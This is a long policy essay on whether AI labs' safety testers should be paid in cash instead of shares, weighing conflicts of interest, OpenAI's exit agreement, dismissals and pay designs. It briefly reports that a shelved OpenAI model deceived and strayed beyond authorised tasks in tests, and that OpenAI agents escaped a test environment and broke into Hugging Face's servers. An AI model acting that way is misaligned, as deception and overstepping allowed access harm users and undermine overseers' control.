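A delay would cost 5% or 20% only if investors changed their minds about the company's future. That could happen, because the leading labs are close together. Amodei called a six-week delay very significant in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers who switch to a better rival model during those weeks may not come back. According to Mowshowitz, the registration statement also says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. If so, holding back one model may also delay the next. The largest losses would probably follow a finding that a model could not be made safe enough to release.

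One release decision can affect most of an AI lab's business at once, because the lab has only a few models, most customers use the newest ones, and investors value the company mainly for what it may earn from models it has not built yet. A bank rarely faces such a decision, because it makes thousands of loans and trades, and losing or refusing one doesn't affect the others.

But this explains only part of the gap between the two checkers' losses. Refusing the €10 million trade lowered the bank's value by 0.02%. If the six-week delay only postpones sales, it lowers the lab's value by about nine times that percentage. The tester's holding is 60 times the team head's €50,000, so most of the gap in that case comes from how much stock testers own. If the delay lowers the lab's value by 5%, the percentage is 250 times the bank's, and the lab's dependence on one model matters more than the size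 of the tester's holding.

### What the share price did after a delay

Anthropic's shares rose after it announced an actual delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing. Amodei said the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) reported a rise of as much as 12%, from $91.88 to $103. A tester with $3 million in shares would have gained between $210,000 and $360,000 on paper.

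This is evidence against the assumption that safety delays always cost shareholders money. Customers and governments may prefer a cautious supplier, and investors may have feared something worse than a six-week delay. But we cannot tell from one morning's trading whether the delay caused the rise.

Other news could have moved the price. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which some investors might have taken as a sign of a very capable model. Amodei's essay announced proposals for legislation that would slow down Anthropic's competitors too. Investors may also have already known about part of the delay, since EconoTimes had reported on the day of the listing that the prospectus disclosed a training delay of more than a month, caused by safeguards against model theft.

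The delay also differed from the kind a tester might cause. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it, and it affected the training of a future model, not a release that customers were expecting that week. A chief executive who chooses to wait can look confident, but if a delay came from a tester finding that a finished model helped people make biological weapons, investors would learn that the product had a fault.

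The share price also moved a great deal without any release decision. According to MarketWatch, the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, a fall of 21%. Someone with $3 million in shares at the opening price lost about $624,000 in two days, slightly more than in the worst column of the table. With swings this large, a tester could hardly tell afterwards what a particular verdict had cost. But the tester could still expect a cost beforehand, and that expectation might influence the verdict.

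### A lab inside a larger company

Google DeepMind's testers should have less at stake, because Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising, video and cloud computing. If the six-week delay costs $2.6 billion at a lab whose parent is worth $4 trillion, the parent's value falls by 0.065%, and a tester with $3 million in its shares loses about $1,950 instead of $5,000. A $300 billion setback would cost the tester $225,000 instead of $600,000.

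That is a real reduction, but it assumes the parent's other businesses carry on as before. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day, a fall of nearly 8%, after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Bard earned almost nothing at the time, but investors worried that a rival's chatbot might replace search, Alphabet's main source of profit. A holding of $3 million would have lost about $230,000 that day. Shares in a diversified parent protect a tester's independence only while investors do not think the parent's other products depend on its AI.

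The Bard episode also shows that a release can cost shareholders money, so a tester who had caught the error and delayed the advertisement would have served their interests.

### The cost of an accident

Shares can also give a tester a reason to be careful, because a serious accident could destroy far more of a lab's value than a delay would. If an accident halved the company's value, the tester with $3 million in shares would lose $1.5 million. If a six-week delay would prevent the accident and cost the tester $5,000, it would be worth it to the tester as long as the chance of an accident was more than about one in 300.

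If the delay would instead lower the company's value by 5%, the tester would lose $150,000 by recommending it, and on money alone would prefer to release the model unless the chance of the accident were above 10%. If the delay would lower the value by 20%, the chance would have to be above 40%. Shares therefore encourage caution when a delay would cost the company little, but discourage it when the company might lose its lead by waiting, which is when managers are likely to press hardest for a release.

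These sums also leave out most of the harm. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A share price falls only by what investors expect the company itself to lose, such as from lawsuits, new regulation or customers leaving. The tester can lose no more than the $3 million, however many people an accident hurts. The US banking agencies had a similar worry about bank shareholders in 2010.

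For an accident to cost a tester money, it also has to happen while the tester still owns the shares. The lock-up terms allow an employee to sell 45% of a holding by spring 2027. An employee who did so would lose nothing on those shares if a model released in December 2026 caused a disaster in summer 2027.

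## Does holding shares keep AI safety staff from objecting?

Holding shares does not stop all staff from objecting. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, many of them probably shareholders, signed a public letter in July 2026 about slowing AI development. Two months later, OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI once threatened to take shares from departing staff who would not promise to keep quiet, and nobody outside the labs can see how often a tester with shares has softened a judgement.

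### The price of leaving OpenAI

The most direct link between holding shares and staying silent is an exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, according to a passage by Piper that the blogger Willison reproduced.

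Under OpenAI's agreement, employees could lose their vested shares for criticizing the company, even though vested shares are supposed to belong to the employee. Banks also take back pay they have already awarded, but they do it to punish misconduct or to recover bonuses when losses come to light.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign (*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). He also said he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). OpenAI has since withdrawn the threat.

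OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat may still have kept people quiet. If everyone signs and says nothing, the company has no reason to take anyone's shares. Piper had noticed that former employees were not talking, which is consistent with an effective threat, although many people avoid criticising a former employer anyway.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, so even a stake of that size does not guarantee silence. But the public knows about Kokotajlo because he refused. A colleague who signed to protect a similar stake could not tell anyone about it, so the public would not hear about the cases in which the agreement worked.

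The episode is good evidence that someone at OpenAI thought the threat of losing equity could keep people quiet. It is weaker evidence that equity affects testers' verdicts, because the agreement covered what people said after they left. The threat worked because OpenAI might cancel the shares, whether or not criticism lowered their value. A company could threaten to cancel a deferred cash bonus in the same way, so the threat didn't depend on tying pay to the firm's results.

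### Two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay for six months before any of their stock vests, so he gave up all of his Anthropic equity by leaving. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Coxon evidently thought that shares could affect what people say about their employer, or at least that the public would suspect so. The prospect of shares did not keep him at Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but he criticised it too. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in his resignation post, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

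Mills pointed out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. This might mean that people with doubts wait for their shares before they speak, but the pattern would look the same if researchers needed years to lose faith in their employer. Under a six-month vesting rule, anyone who stays for years will have some vested stock by the time they leave.

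Coxon's case also has little to do with testing. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and did not judge whether models were safe to release. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about the future because he thought a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought researchers at the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. If Coxon is right, many would stay quiet and keep working even on a fixed salary. A tester who believes a delay would only hand the lead to a less careful company has a reason to recommend release even without owning shares.

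### Objections from people who stayed

The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks later, and Hubinger very probably held some.

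Few companies would welcome such a statement from a senior employee just before a listing, but it was close to Anthropic's official position, since the company had warned investors of existential risks in its prospectus. A tester risks less by giving a general warning about AI than by reporting a specific finding about a model that colleagues want to release next week. Hubinger's post shows that a senior safety researcher could speak bluntly about the technology and keep his job, but not how easily a more junior tester could oppose a launch.

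Larger groups have also objected. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks after other channels have failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". This refers to the companies' incentives, not the signers' own shares.

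Two years later a much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Of its more than 1,100 signers, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by former employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

The number of people signing public objections rose from a little over a dozen to more than a thousand in years when the labs' valuations rose steeply. This is some evidence that holding shares does not strongly deter staff from objecting, because if it did, objections should have become rarer as employees' stakes grew. But the labs also hired many more people in those years, and the models became more alarming, which may explain some of the rise.

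Signing also carried fairly little risk. It is hard to punish one person among 1,100 signers, and a government policy that slowed every lab would not put the signer's own company behind its rivals. A tester who recommends delaying a model has neither protection, because few people share responsibility for the recommendation and the delay would set back only the tester's company.

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These doubts count against the idea that shares make staff sincerely believe whatever suits the company. They are weaker evidence about whether staff give in to pressure or are deliberately lenient, because someone can have serious doubts and still leave them out of a formal recommendation.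 It is unclear from the report how many of the doubters were safety testers.

### The model OpenAI did not release

A shelved model is better evidence than a letter because it shows that unfavourable results reached the people in charge and changed a decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that internal tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

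OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, so some of the people who ran these tests and acted on the results were very probably shareholders. Their shares did not stop them from finding the faults or holding the model back.

The decision may have cost them little, though. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Using the earlier figures for Anthropic, a six-week delay that only postponed sales would cost a tester with $3 million in shares about $5,000. The faults were also bad for business, since business customers do not want software that deceives its users or does things they have not authorised.

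OpenAI had another reason to be careful that autumn. In July it had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A similar incident could have hurt OpenAI's value more than a missed launch, so even a shareholder who cared only about money might have wanted to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

It is harder for a tester to stay independent when a model would sell well and its danger is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's safety bar can stop a release, but not where OpenAI would have set the bar, or how the testers would have read a borderline result, if nobody involved had owned shares.

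### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Within days of shelving the model, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

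OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

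The three researchers each gave their own explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. In their joint letter, the researchers wrote that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
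- Balesni had discussed with outsiders how AI companies could keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

They also denied leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished safety staff for something they considered part of their work, but if OpenAI's is, the dismissals are little evidence of what happens to people who object.

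Other employees also do not know which account is right, so they could become more cautious in either case. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Their evidence for a chilling effect is mostly their own impression of former colleagues, and the doubts Axios reported in November suggest that not all of OpenAI's staff had fallen silent.

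The law gives such employees limited protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California protects whistleblowers who report a problem to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. It does not protect those who go to the press or private groups, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Bullock had not formed a firm opinion on the dismissals but thought the law probably should not cover disclosures of this kind.

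It is not publicly known how much unvested equity the three had, or whether they lost any. They do not mention shares in their letter. But employees who leave a technology company usually forfeit their unvested equity, so dismissal can cost them far more than a delay.

Suppose half of the tester's $3 million in shares from the earlier example is unvested. Being fired would cost the tester $1.5 million in unvested shares alone, ten times the loss from a delay that lowers the company's value by 5%. If objecting raised the chance of being fired by only one percentage point, the expected loss would be $15,000, three times what the tester would lose from a six-week delay that only postponed sales.

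Unvested shares put pressure on a tester in two ways. They fall in value when the company does, and the tester stands to lose them if fired. An unvested cash award of $1.5 million would remove the first pressure but not the second.

Some pressures on safety staff don't involve money. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A researcher on a fixed salary would have faced the same pressure.

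### The people nobody hears about

Most of these cases became public because somebody resigned, signed a letter, spoke to a reporter or lost a job. These people are not a fair sample of safety staff. They may care more about safety than their colleagues, have more savings, or find it easier to get another job.

Counting the shareholders who object in public cannot show whether shares deter objections unless we also know how many people had doubts and how many of them would have objected if they had owned no shares. Suppose two labs each have 100 testers who own shares and have serious doubts about a model. At the first lab, shares make no difference and five testers object. At the second, ten would have objected without shares, but their shares deter half of them, so an outsider sees five objectors at both labs.

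Softened judgements are even harder to detect than silence. Suppose a lab requires stronger safeguards if testers think there is at least a 10% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A tester whose unbiased estimate would be 12% writes 8%. The lab releases the model with its usual safeguards, nobody resigns or complains, and the report looks like any other careful assessment.

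Asking the tester whether holding shares influenced them would not reveal much either, because they could sincerely deny it and be wrong. In Moore and colleagues' simulated company sales, the agents badly underestimated how far their role had swayed them.

If a model that testers had cleared later caused serious harm, investigators would look for signs that the testers' shares had biased them but, as at UBS, could hardly tell such bias from an ordinary mistake.

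Comparing employees who hold many shares with those who hold few would also be misleading. People who stay at a lab for years collect more shares, while those who lose faith in it tend to leave, as Coxon did after four months. Long-serving staff may therefore have more shares and fewer doubts, even if holding shares has no effect on their views.

No lab has published a comparison of testers with and without equity. Anthropic may have hardly any testers without shares to compare, since nearly everyone there appears to hold a stake.

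## Should AI safety testers be paid in cash instead of shares?

There is a good case for paying safety testers in cash instead of shares, provided that the lab keeps their total pay about the same. This would remove one influence on their judgement, but others would remain, and the executives who make release decisions would still hold shares. The best reason to keep paying testers in shares is that colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the tester loses money by giving it.

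### Scholl's argument

Adam Scholl made the proposal in September 2024 in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post of a few paragraphs on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The argument has four premises:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release.
2. This equity will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing models.
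3. People who would lose a great deal of money by raising an alarm may fail to raise it.
4. Paying these people in cash would avoid the conflict of interest.

Scholl concluded in a post that labs should pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. The proposal depends on the idea that a conflict of interest from holding shares might keep evaluators from raising an alarm, but the post only implies this.

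The claim about how labs pay their staff is the easiest to confirm, at least for Anthropic, where the average employee's stake was worth about $43.9 million at the listing price. It is less clear who counts as a risk evaluator. One commenter on the post thought that company leaders, as well as safety staff, had the most influence over risk evaluation. A reform that covered both groups would do more but would be much harder to carry out.

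Some safety decisions would lower the value of a lab's shares much more than others. The shares would almost certainly collapse if the lab stopped building models altogether, but a delay can have little effect, and Anthropic's shares rose after it announced one. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend, at least most of the time. If they are right, a safety fault is usually a product fault too, and shareholders gain when a tester finds it. The premise that safety decisions lower the value of shares is therefore too broad. It holds when a model would sell well and most of the harm would fall on other people, which is when a lab most needs independent testers.

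The claim that money keeps people from raising an alarm has the least direct evidence. In the audit committee experiment, pay linked to a company's value did bias reports, but nobody has run a similar test at an AI lab. One reader wondered whether someone whose judgement depends on equity is right for the job at all. Another answered that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious in a given case that human survival is at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is that ambiguous.

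Cash would also remove the conflict more slowly than Scholl suggested. Suppose the tester with $3 million in shares receives another $500,000 in shares each year. If the lab switches to cash in January and the share price stays the same, the tester ends the year with $3 million in shares instead of $3.5 million, only 14% less. Even a tester who had never owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a decision to stop building models, because the company might close and their salary would end.

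### Warnings that cost the tester money

A commenter under Scholl's post favoured paying testers in cash, but described the strongest objection they knew of. If a tester who owns as many shares as everyone else recommends a delay, colleagues can see that the tester is giving up money, so they have more reason to believe the warning is sincere. Economists call this a costly signal, which is convincing because it is expensive to fake.

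Paying testers in cash could help a lab, but it would also have a drawback. As an example with invented figures, suppose testers examine 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. Testers with shares need stronger evidence before they give a warning, so they give fewer warnings.

| | Testers with cash pay | Testers with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 dangerous models | 9 | 7 |
| Warnings about the 90 safe models | 18 | 5 |
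| Share of warnings that are correct | 33% | 58% |

If managers act on every warning, the testers paid in cash stop nine dangerous models and the testers paid in shares stop seven. If managers instead ignore any group of testers that is wrong more often than right, the testers paid in cash stop none, while the testers paid in shares still stop seven.

Shares make warnings more credible only by discouraging some of them. The discouraged warnings may include true ones, because a tester with an ambiguous result doesn't know whether a warning would be false. Anyone who defends shares as a costly signal therefore has to accept that shares influence what testers report, and cannot also argue that shares make no difference to a conscientious tester.

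Someone replied to the commenter that this was backwards. In a sound process, they said, the evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then takes actions, preferably ones it chose in advance. They said the process is broken if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost the evaluator. The commenter agreed, but did not expect labs to have a sound process and thought it would be tricky to choose the right actions in advance.

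They disagree mostly about how managers treat warnings. The published frameworks suggest that managers keep considerable discretion. At OpenAI, for example, leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Where leaders have that choice, a tester's credibility matters, and the objection has some force. It would matter less if the lab had to delay a model whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed level.

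A warning that could lower the value of the speaker's own shares may also persuade colleagues more than outsiders. In a discussion of another researcher's move to Anthropic, one commenter imagined an employee telling colleagues that a decision would be bad for everyone's equity, including their own, but that they had to do what was right. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is in a company's interest, and many believe that labs talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they could take a shareholder's warning for marketing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage.

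Jacob Coxon seems to have expected this reaction when he left Anthropic. His resignation post, which had more than 115 million views when Mills reported on it, said "This is not a marketing stunt." Giving up his Anthropic shares was also a costly signal, but it left him with no further stake in the company's value. A tester who declined shares on joining could send a similar signal once, whereas a tester who keeps them has to take a new financial loss with each warning.

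### The loyalty of colleagues

The same commenter gave a second reason to pay testers like everyone else. Their colleagues will then think of them as part of the group and feel some loyalty towards them. If testers have a different contract, colleagues may see them as a rival camp of AI safety people and be less willing to respect a decision that costs the company a lot.

Anthropic staff who chose cash over shares might seem to be taking sides in a culture clash. In November 2026 Nolan described a clash there that involved "IPO hopefuls", who looked forward to the stock market listing, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers.

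However, the evidence from banks suggests that a checker's standing depends more on how much they earn than on whether they earn it in shares. Ellul and Yerramilli's index of strong risk management included the chief risk officer's rank and relative pay, excluding shares and options. A tester with a high cash salary and direct access to the board could have plenty of influence.

Loyalty can also bias judgment. In Moore and colleagues' simulated company sales, being answerable to one side biased people's private valuations even when they earned a flat fee. Colleagues listen more to a tester they treat as one of their own, but that tester may also become more inclined to find their model safe. Shared equity may strengthen both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger at a lab.

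### A stake in avoiding disaster

Another argument for paying testers in shares is that a stake in the company's long-term health makes them careful. Banking regulators want senior risk officers to hold shares for the same reason.

Some writers on bank pay doubt that stock has this effect. An article in Fortune (2014) argued that stock-based pay plans had encouraged excessive risk-taking at financial firms. Its example was Dick Fuld, who received most of his pay in stock while running Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. The article suggested paying executives in cash, with restrictions. Fuld's large stake in the bank clearly did not guarantee caution, but one case cannot show how he would have behaved with a cash salary.

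The defence of paying testers in shares is weaker still at a frontier lab, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Gordon, in *Corporate Governance and Executive Compensation in Financial Firms*, explained how a similar problem at banks depends on what else a shareholder owns. When a very large bank fails, it damages the whole economy, so an investor with shares in many companies loses money on the others too. That investor therefore has much more reason to care about the wider harm than somebody whose wealth is mostly in one company.

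Suppose a tester has $3 million in a fund that invests in the whole stock market, and the lab makes up 1.5% of the fund. A delay that lowers the lab's value by 5% costs the tester $2,250. An accident that lowers all share prices by 10% costs the tester $300,000. A tester who considered only money would prefer the delay if the chance of an accident were above 0.75%. The threshold was 10% for the tester whose $3 million was all in the lab.

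Whether they are paid in cash or shares, testers might lose far more than money in a serious accident, as might everyone else. Someone who believes that a model could kill them and their family does not need shares to make them careful. Shares add a financial reason to avoid smaller problems that would hurt the company, such as a data leak or a lawsuit. That is useful, but lawyers, customers and product managers also have reasons to prevent those problems.

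### Why Carlsmith accepted shares

The fullest public answer to Scholl from someone at a lab came from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher formerly at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, November 2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he acknowledged that holding equity could make him less willing to push for things that would harm the company commercially.

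Scholl asked him in a comment why he felt comfortable taking equity. Scholl wrote that someone in such a job should ideally not stand to lose huge sums if they judge further training or release unsafe. Scholl also thought that people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies, but admitted that this is difficult when AI affects so much of the stock market.

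Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and described two ways it could do harm. Equity can bias a person's beliefs, for instance when they evaluate a model's safety. It can also give a person with accurate beliefs a reason to act against the world's interests. He thought refusing equity would solve much of this problem. He also thought outsiders would benefit from being able to see that he had no such bias, though he cared more about avoiding the bias itself than about how he appeared to others.

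He took the equity anyway, because the amount was too large to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and he guessed that many effective altruists should be glad on balance that various Anthropic employees had not refused theirs. He also valued his own freedom and security, the ability to change careers or fund his own projects, and being able to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest. He would keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and would sell or give up the shares if his role or the situation changed.

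This plan may become harder to follow as the shares rise in value. Giving up the same Anthropic stake cost more than four times as much at the listing as in February 2026. The person with the conflict of interest also has to decide whether it has become too serious. Carlsmith had a similar worry about the company, writing in a footnote that he was wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing good things at a significant cost to its commercial success.

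Giving the money away does not remove the conflict either, and can enlarge the stake. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote in the discussion that the company matches employees' donations of equity. The match is three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

Suppose an early employee with $3 million in shares pledges half to charities, which would receive $6 million with a three-to-one match. If the match also comes in shares and bad news about a model lowers the share price by 5%, the charities would lose $300,000 and the employee $75,000. Without the pledge, the employee would have lost $150,000. For someone who cares as much about the charities as about their own wealth, the pledge therefore raises the loss from $150,000 to $375,000.

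### Four questions about pay

Carlsmith also pointed out that a personal choice about equity is different from a policy, and that there are several possible policies. He separated four questions:

- Would it be good, and realistic, for no employee at a frontier lab to hold equity?
- If not, should labs pay at least their safety staff in cash, while keeping their total pay comparable to other employees'?
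- If labs do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less than everyone else?
- If labs change nothing, should other people expect safety staff to take very large pay cuts voluntarily in order to avoid the conflict?

Scholl proposes paying safety testers in cash without lowering their total pay. Cutting their pay would have a serious disadvantage. As Carlsmith noted, it would make safety work less attractive than building more capable models, especially to people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. He thought many strong AI researchers might be in this group, and that the group would grow as safety became more prominent. The Financial Stability Forum gave banks the same warning about underpaying control staff in 2009.

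Comparable cash pay avoids most, but not all, of this problem. A tester who accepted $700,000 in cash instead of shares of equal value in February 2026 would have missed a gain of about $2.3 million by the listing. The exchange would have been fair at the time, since the shares might have fallen. But people often join a fast-growing company because they expect its shares to rise, and an offer without shares will look worse to them. A researcher who moves between building models and testing them would also have to change contracts each time.

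Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to paying testers in cash. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Testers are only some of these people, so a lab could pay them generously in cash without raising its total wage bill much.

A ban on equity for every employee would solve the problem of different contracts by giving testers and their colleagues the same kind of pay, and it would also cover the leaders. But it would be far more expensive, and at a company whose founders each own about 1.4% of the shares, it would mean buying out the people who control the company or diluting their stakes.

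### Bias without shares

Thomas, who worked on pretraining, argued that equity is the wrong thing to worry about. He wrote that when he argued inside Anthropic for something commercially costly, he did not notice his shares affecting him and was not sure he had ever thought of them. He believed that his social environment, his stable high-status job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings affected him much more. He thought even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times as much influence as equity on a person's views of these questions.

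He also argued, without relying on self-knowledge, that he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he had no equity, by his estimate. Many of his colleagues plan to give their shares to causes like the ones he supports, and together they own vastly more than he does. If the company succeeds, those causes will receive a great deal of money whether or not he owns any shares.

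A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt him. The simulated company sales support both sides, because the agents underestimated their own bias, but that bias came more from their role than from their pay.

A tester paid in cash also still depends on the employer. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 exposed the risks of self-policing by AI companies. A tester on cash pay could lose their job in the same way. If a lab replaces shares with salary of equal value, the tester has more cash income to lose by annoying a manager.

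None of this is a reason to keep the shares if replacing them is cheap. A hospital can forbid its doctors to own shares in a drug company even if it cannot stop them from liking the company's sales staff. But if Thomas is right about the relative size of these influences, a lab that switches to cash should expect only a small improvement in its testers' judgement. The lab would be wrong to treat cash pay as proof that its testers are independent and drop other protections, such as outside review.

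### Choosing people instead of changing pay

No frontier lab appears to have publicly accepted or rejected Scholl's proposal. A reader who later commented on the post thought outsiders could learn something from whether labs adopt it, because the change looks easy to make unless a company has incentives that people claim it does not have. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because a lab might also decide against it because of taxes, recruitment or difficulty deciding who counts as a tester.

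Anthropic has tried to address part of the problem in hiring. Mills reported in August 2026, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Every candidate has a culture interview, and one recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

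By asking this question, Anthropic shows that it takes the influence of money on its staff seriously, but the question is a weak test because candidates can guess which answer the company hopes to hear. According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had answered honestly and said they would not be happy. Someone who admits this may well be more truthful about a bad test result than someone who has rehearsed a better answer. Even a sincere candidate can only say how they feel before owning any shares, and they may feel differently after owning $3 million worth for two years.

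### The people who make the decision

Carlsmith noted that the conflict is worst for a company's leaders, who have more equity and more influence. Any fall in Anthropic's value costs a co-founder over 6,600 times what it costs the tester with $3 million in shares. If the leaders can overrule the testers, worrying about the testers' shares may seem pointless.

But a tester's report affects what a leader has to do to release a model. Take the earlier example of a lab that requires stronger safeguards once testers put the risk of helping a novice make a biological weapon at 10% or more. If a biased tester writes 8%, the leader can release the model without overruling anyone. If the tester writes an honest 12%, the leader has to add the safeguards, change the rule or reject the estimate. Colleagues would know what the leader chose, and a board member or outside reviewer could ask why.

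This advantage disappears if nobody outside management sees the estimate, or if leaders can choose a more agreeable tester next time. Cash pay for testers is therefore most useful at a lab that also records their estimates before the decision and shows them to people who do not answer to the chief executive. Without those arrangements, the lab could keep the 12% estimate on file and still sell the model.

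## How could a lab restructure its testers' pay?

A lab could start paying its testers in cash instead of shares at the next pay review, which would cost about $30 million a year for 50 people. Shares that testers already own are a bigger problem, because a holding built up over several years can be worth far more than a year's pay. Paying in cash also wouldn't stop managers from dismissing or sidelining a tester, so a lab would have to combine several changes.

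Suppose a tester receives a salary of $300,000 and $600,000 a year in equity. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal, a commenter similarly estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000, about two thirds of it in equity. Fore (2026) reports a higher average for stock compensation at OpenAI in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

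If the lab's value falls by 5% while the tester holds a full year's award, the tester loses $30,000. Technology companies often grant four years of equity at once, and the same fall would reduce a $2.4 million grant by $120,000.

### Cash instead of new shares

In the simplest design, the lab fixes the value of the award on the grant date and pays that amount in cash on the dates when the equity would have vested. The tester receives $50,000 a month on top of salary, whatever happens to the share price. The lab can use the same pay scale as for everyone else, so nobody has to judge the tester's work to make the switch.

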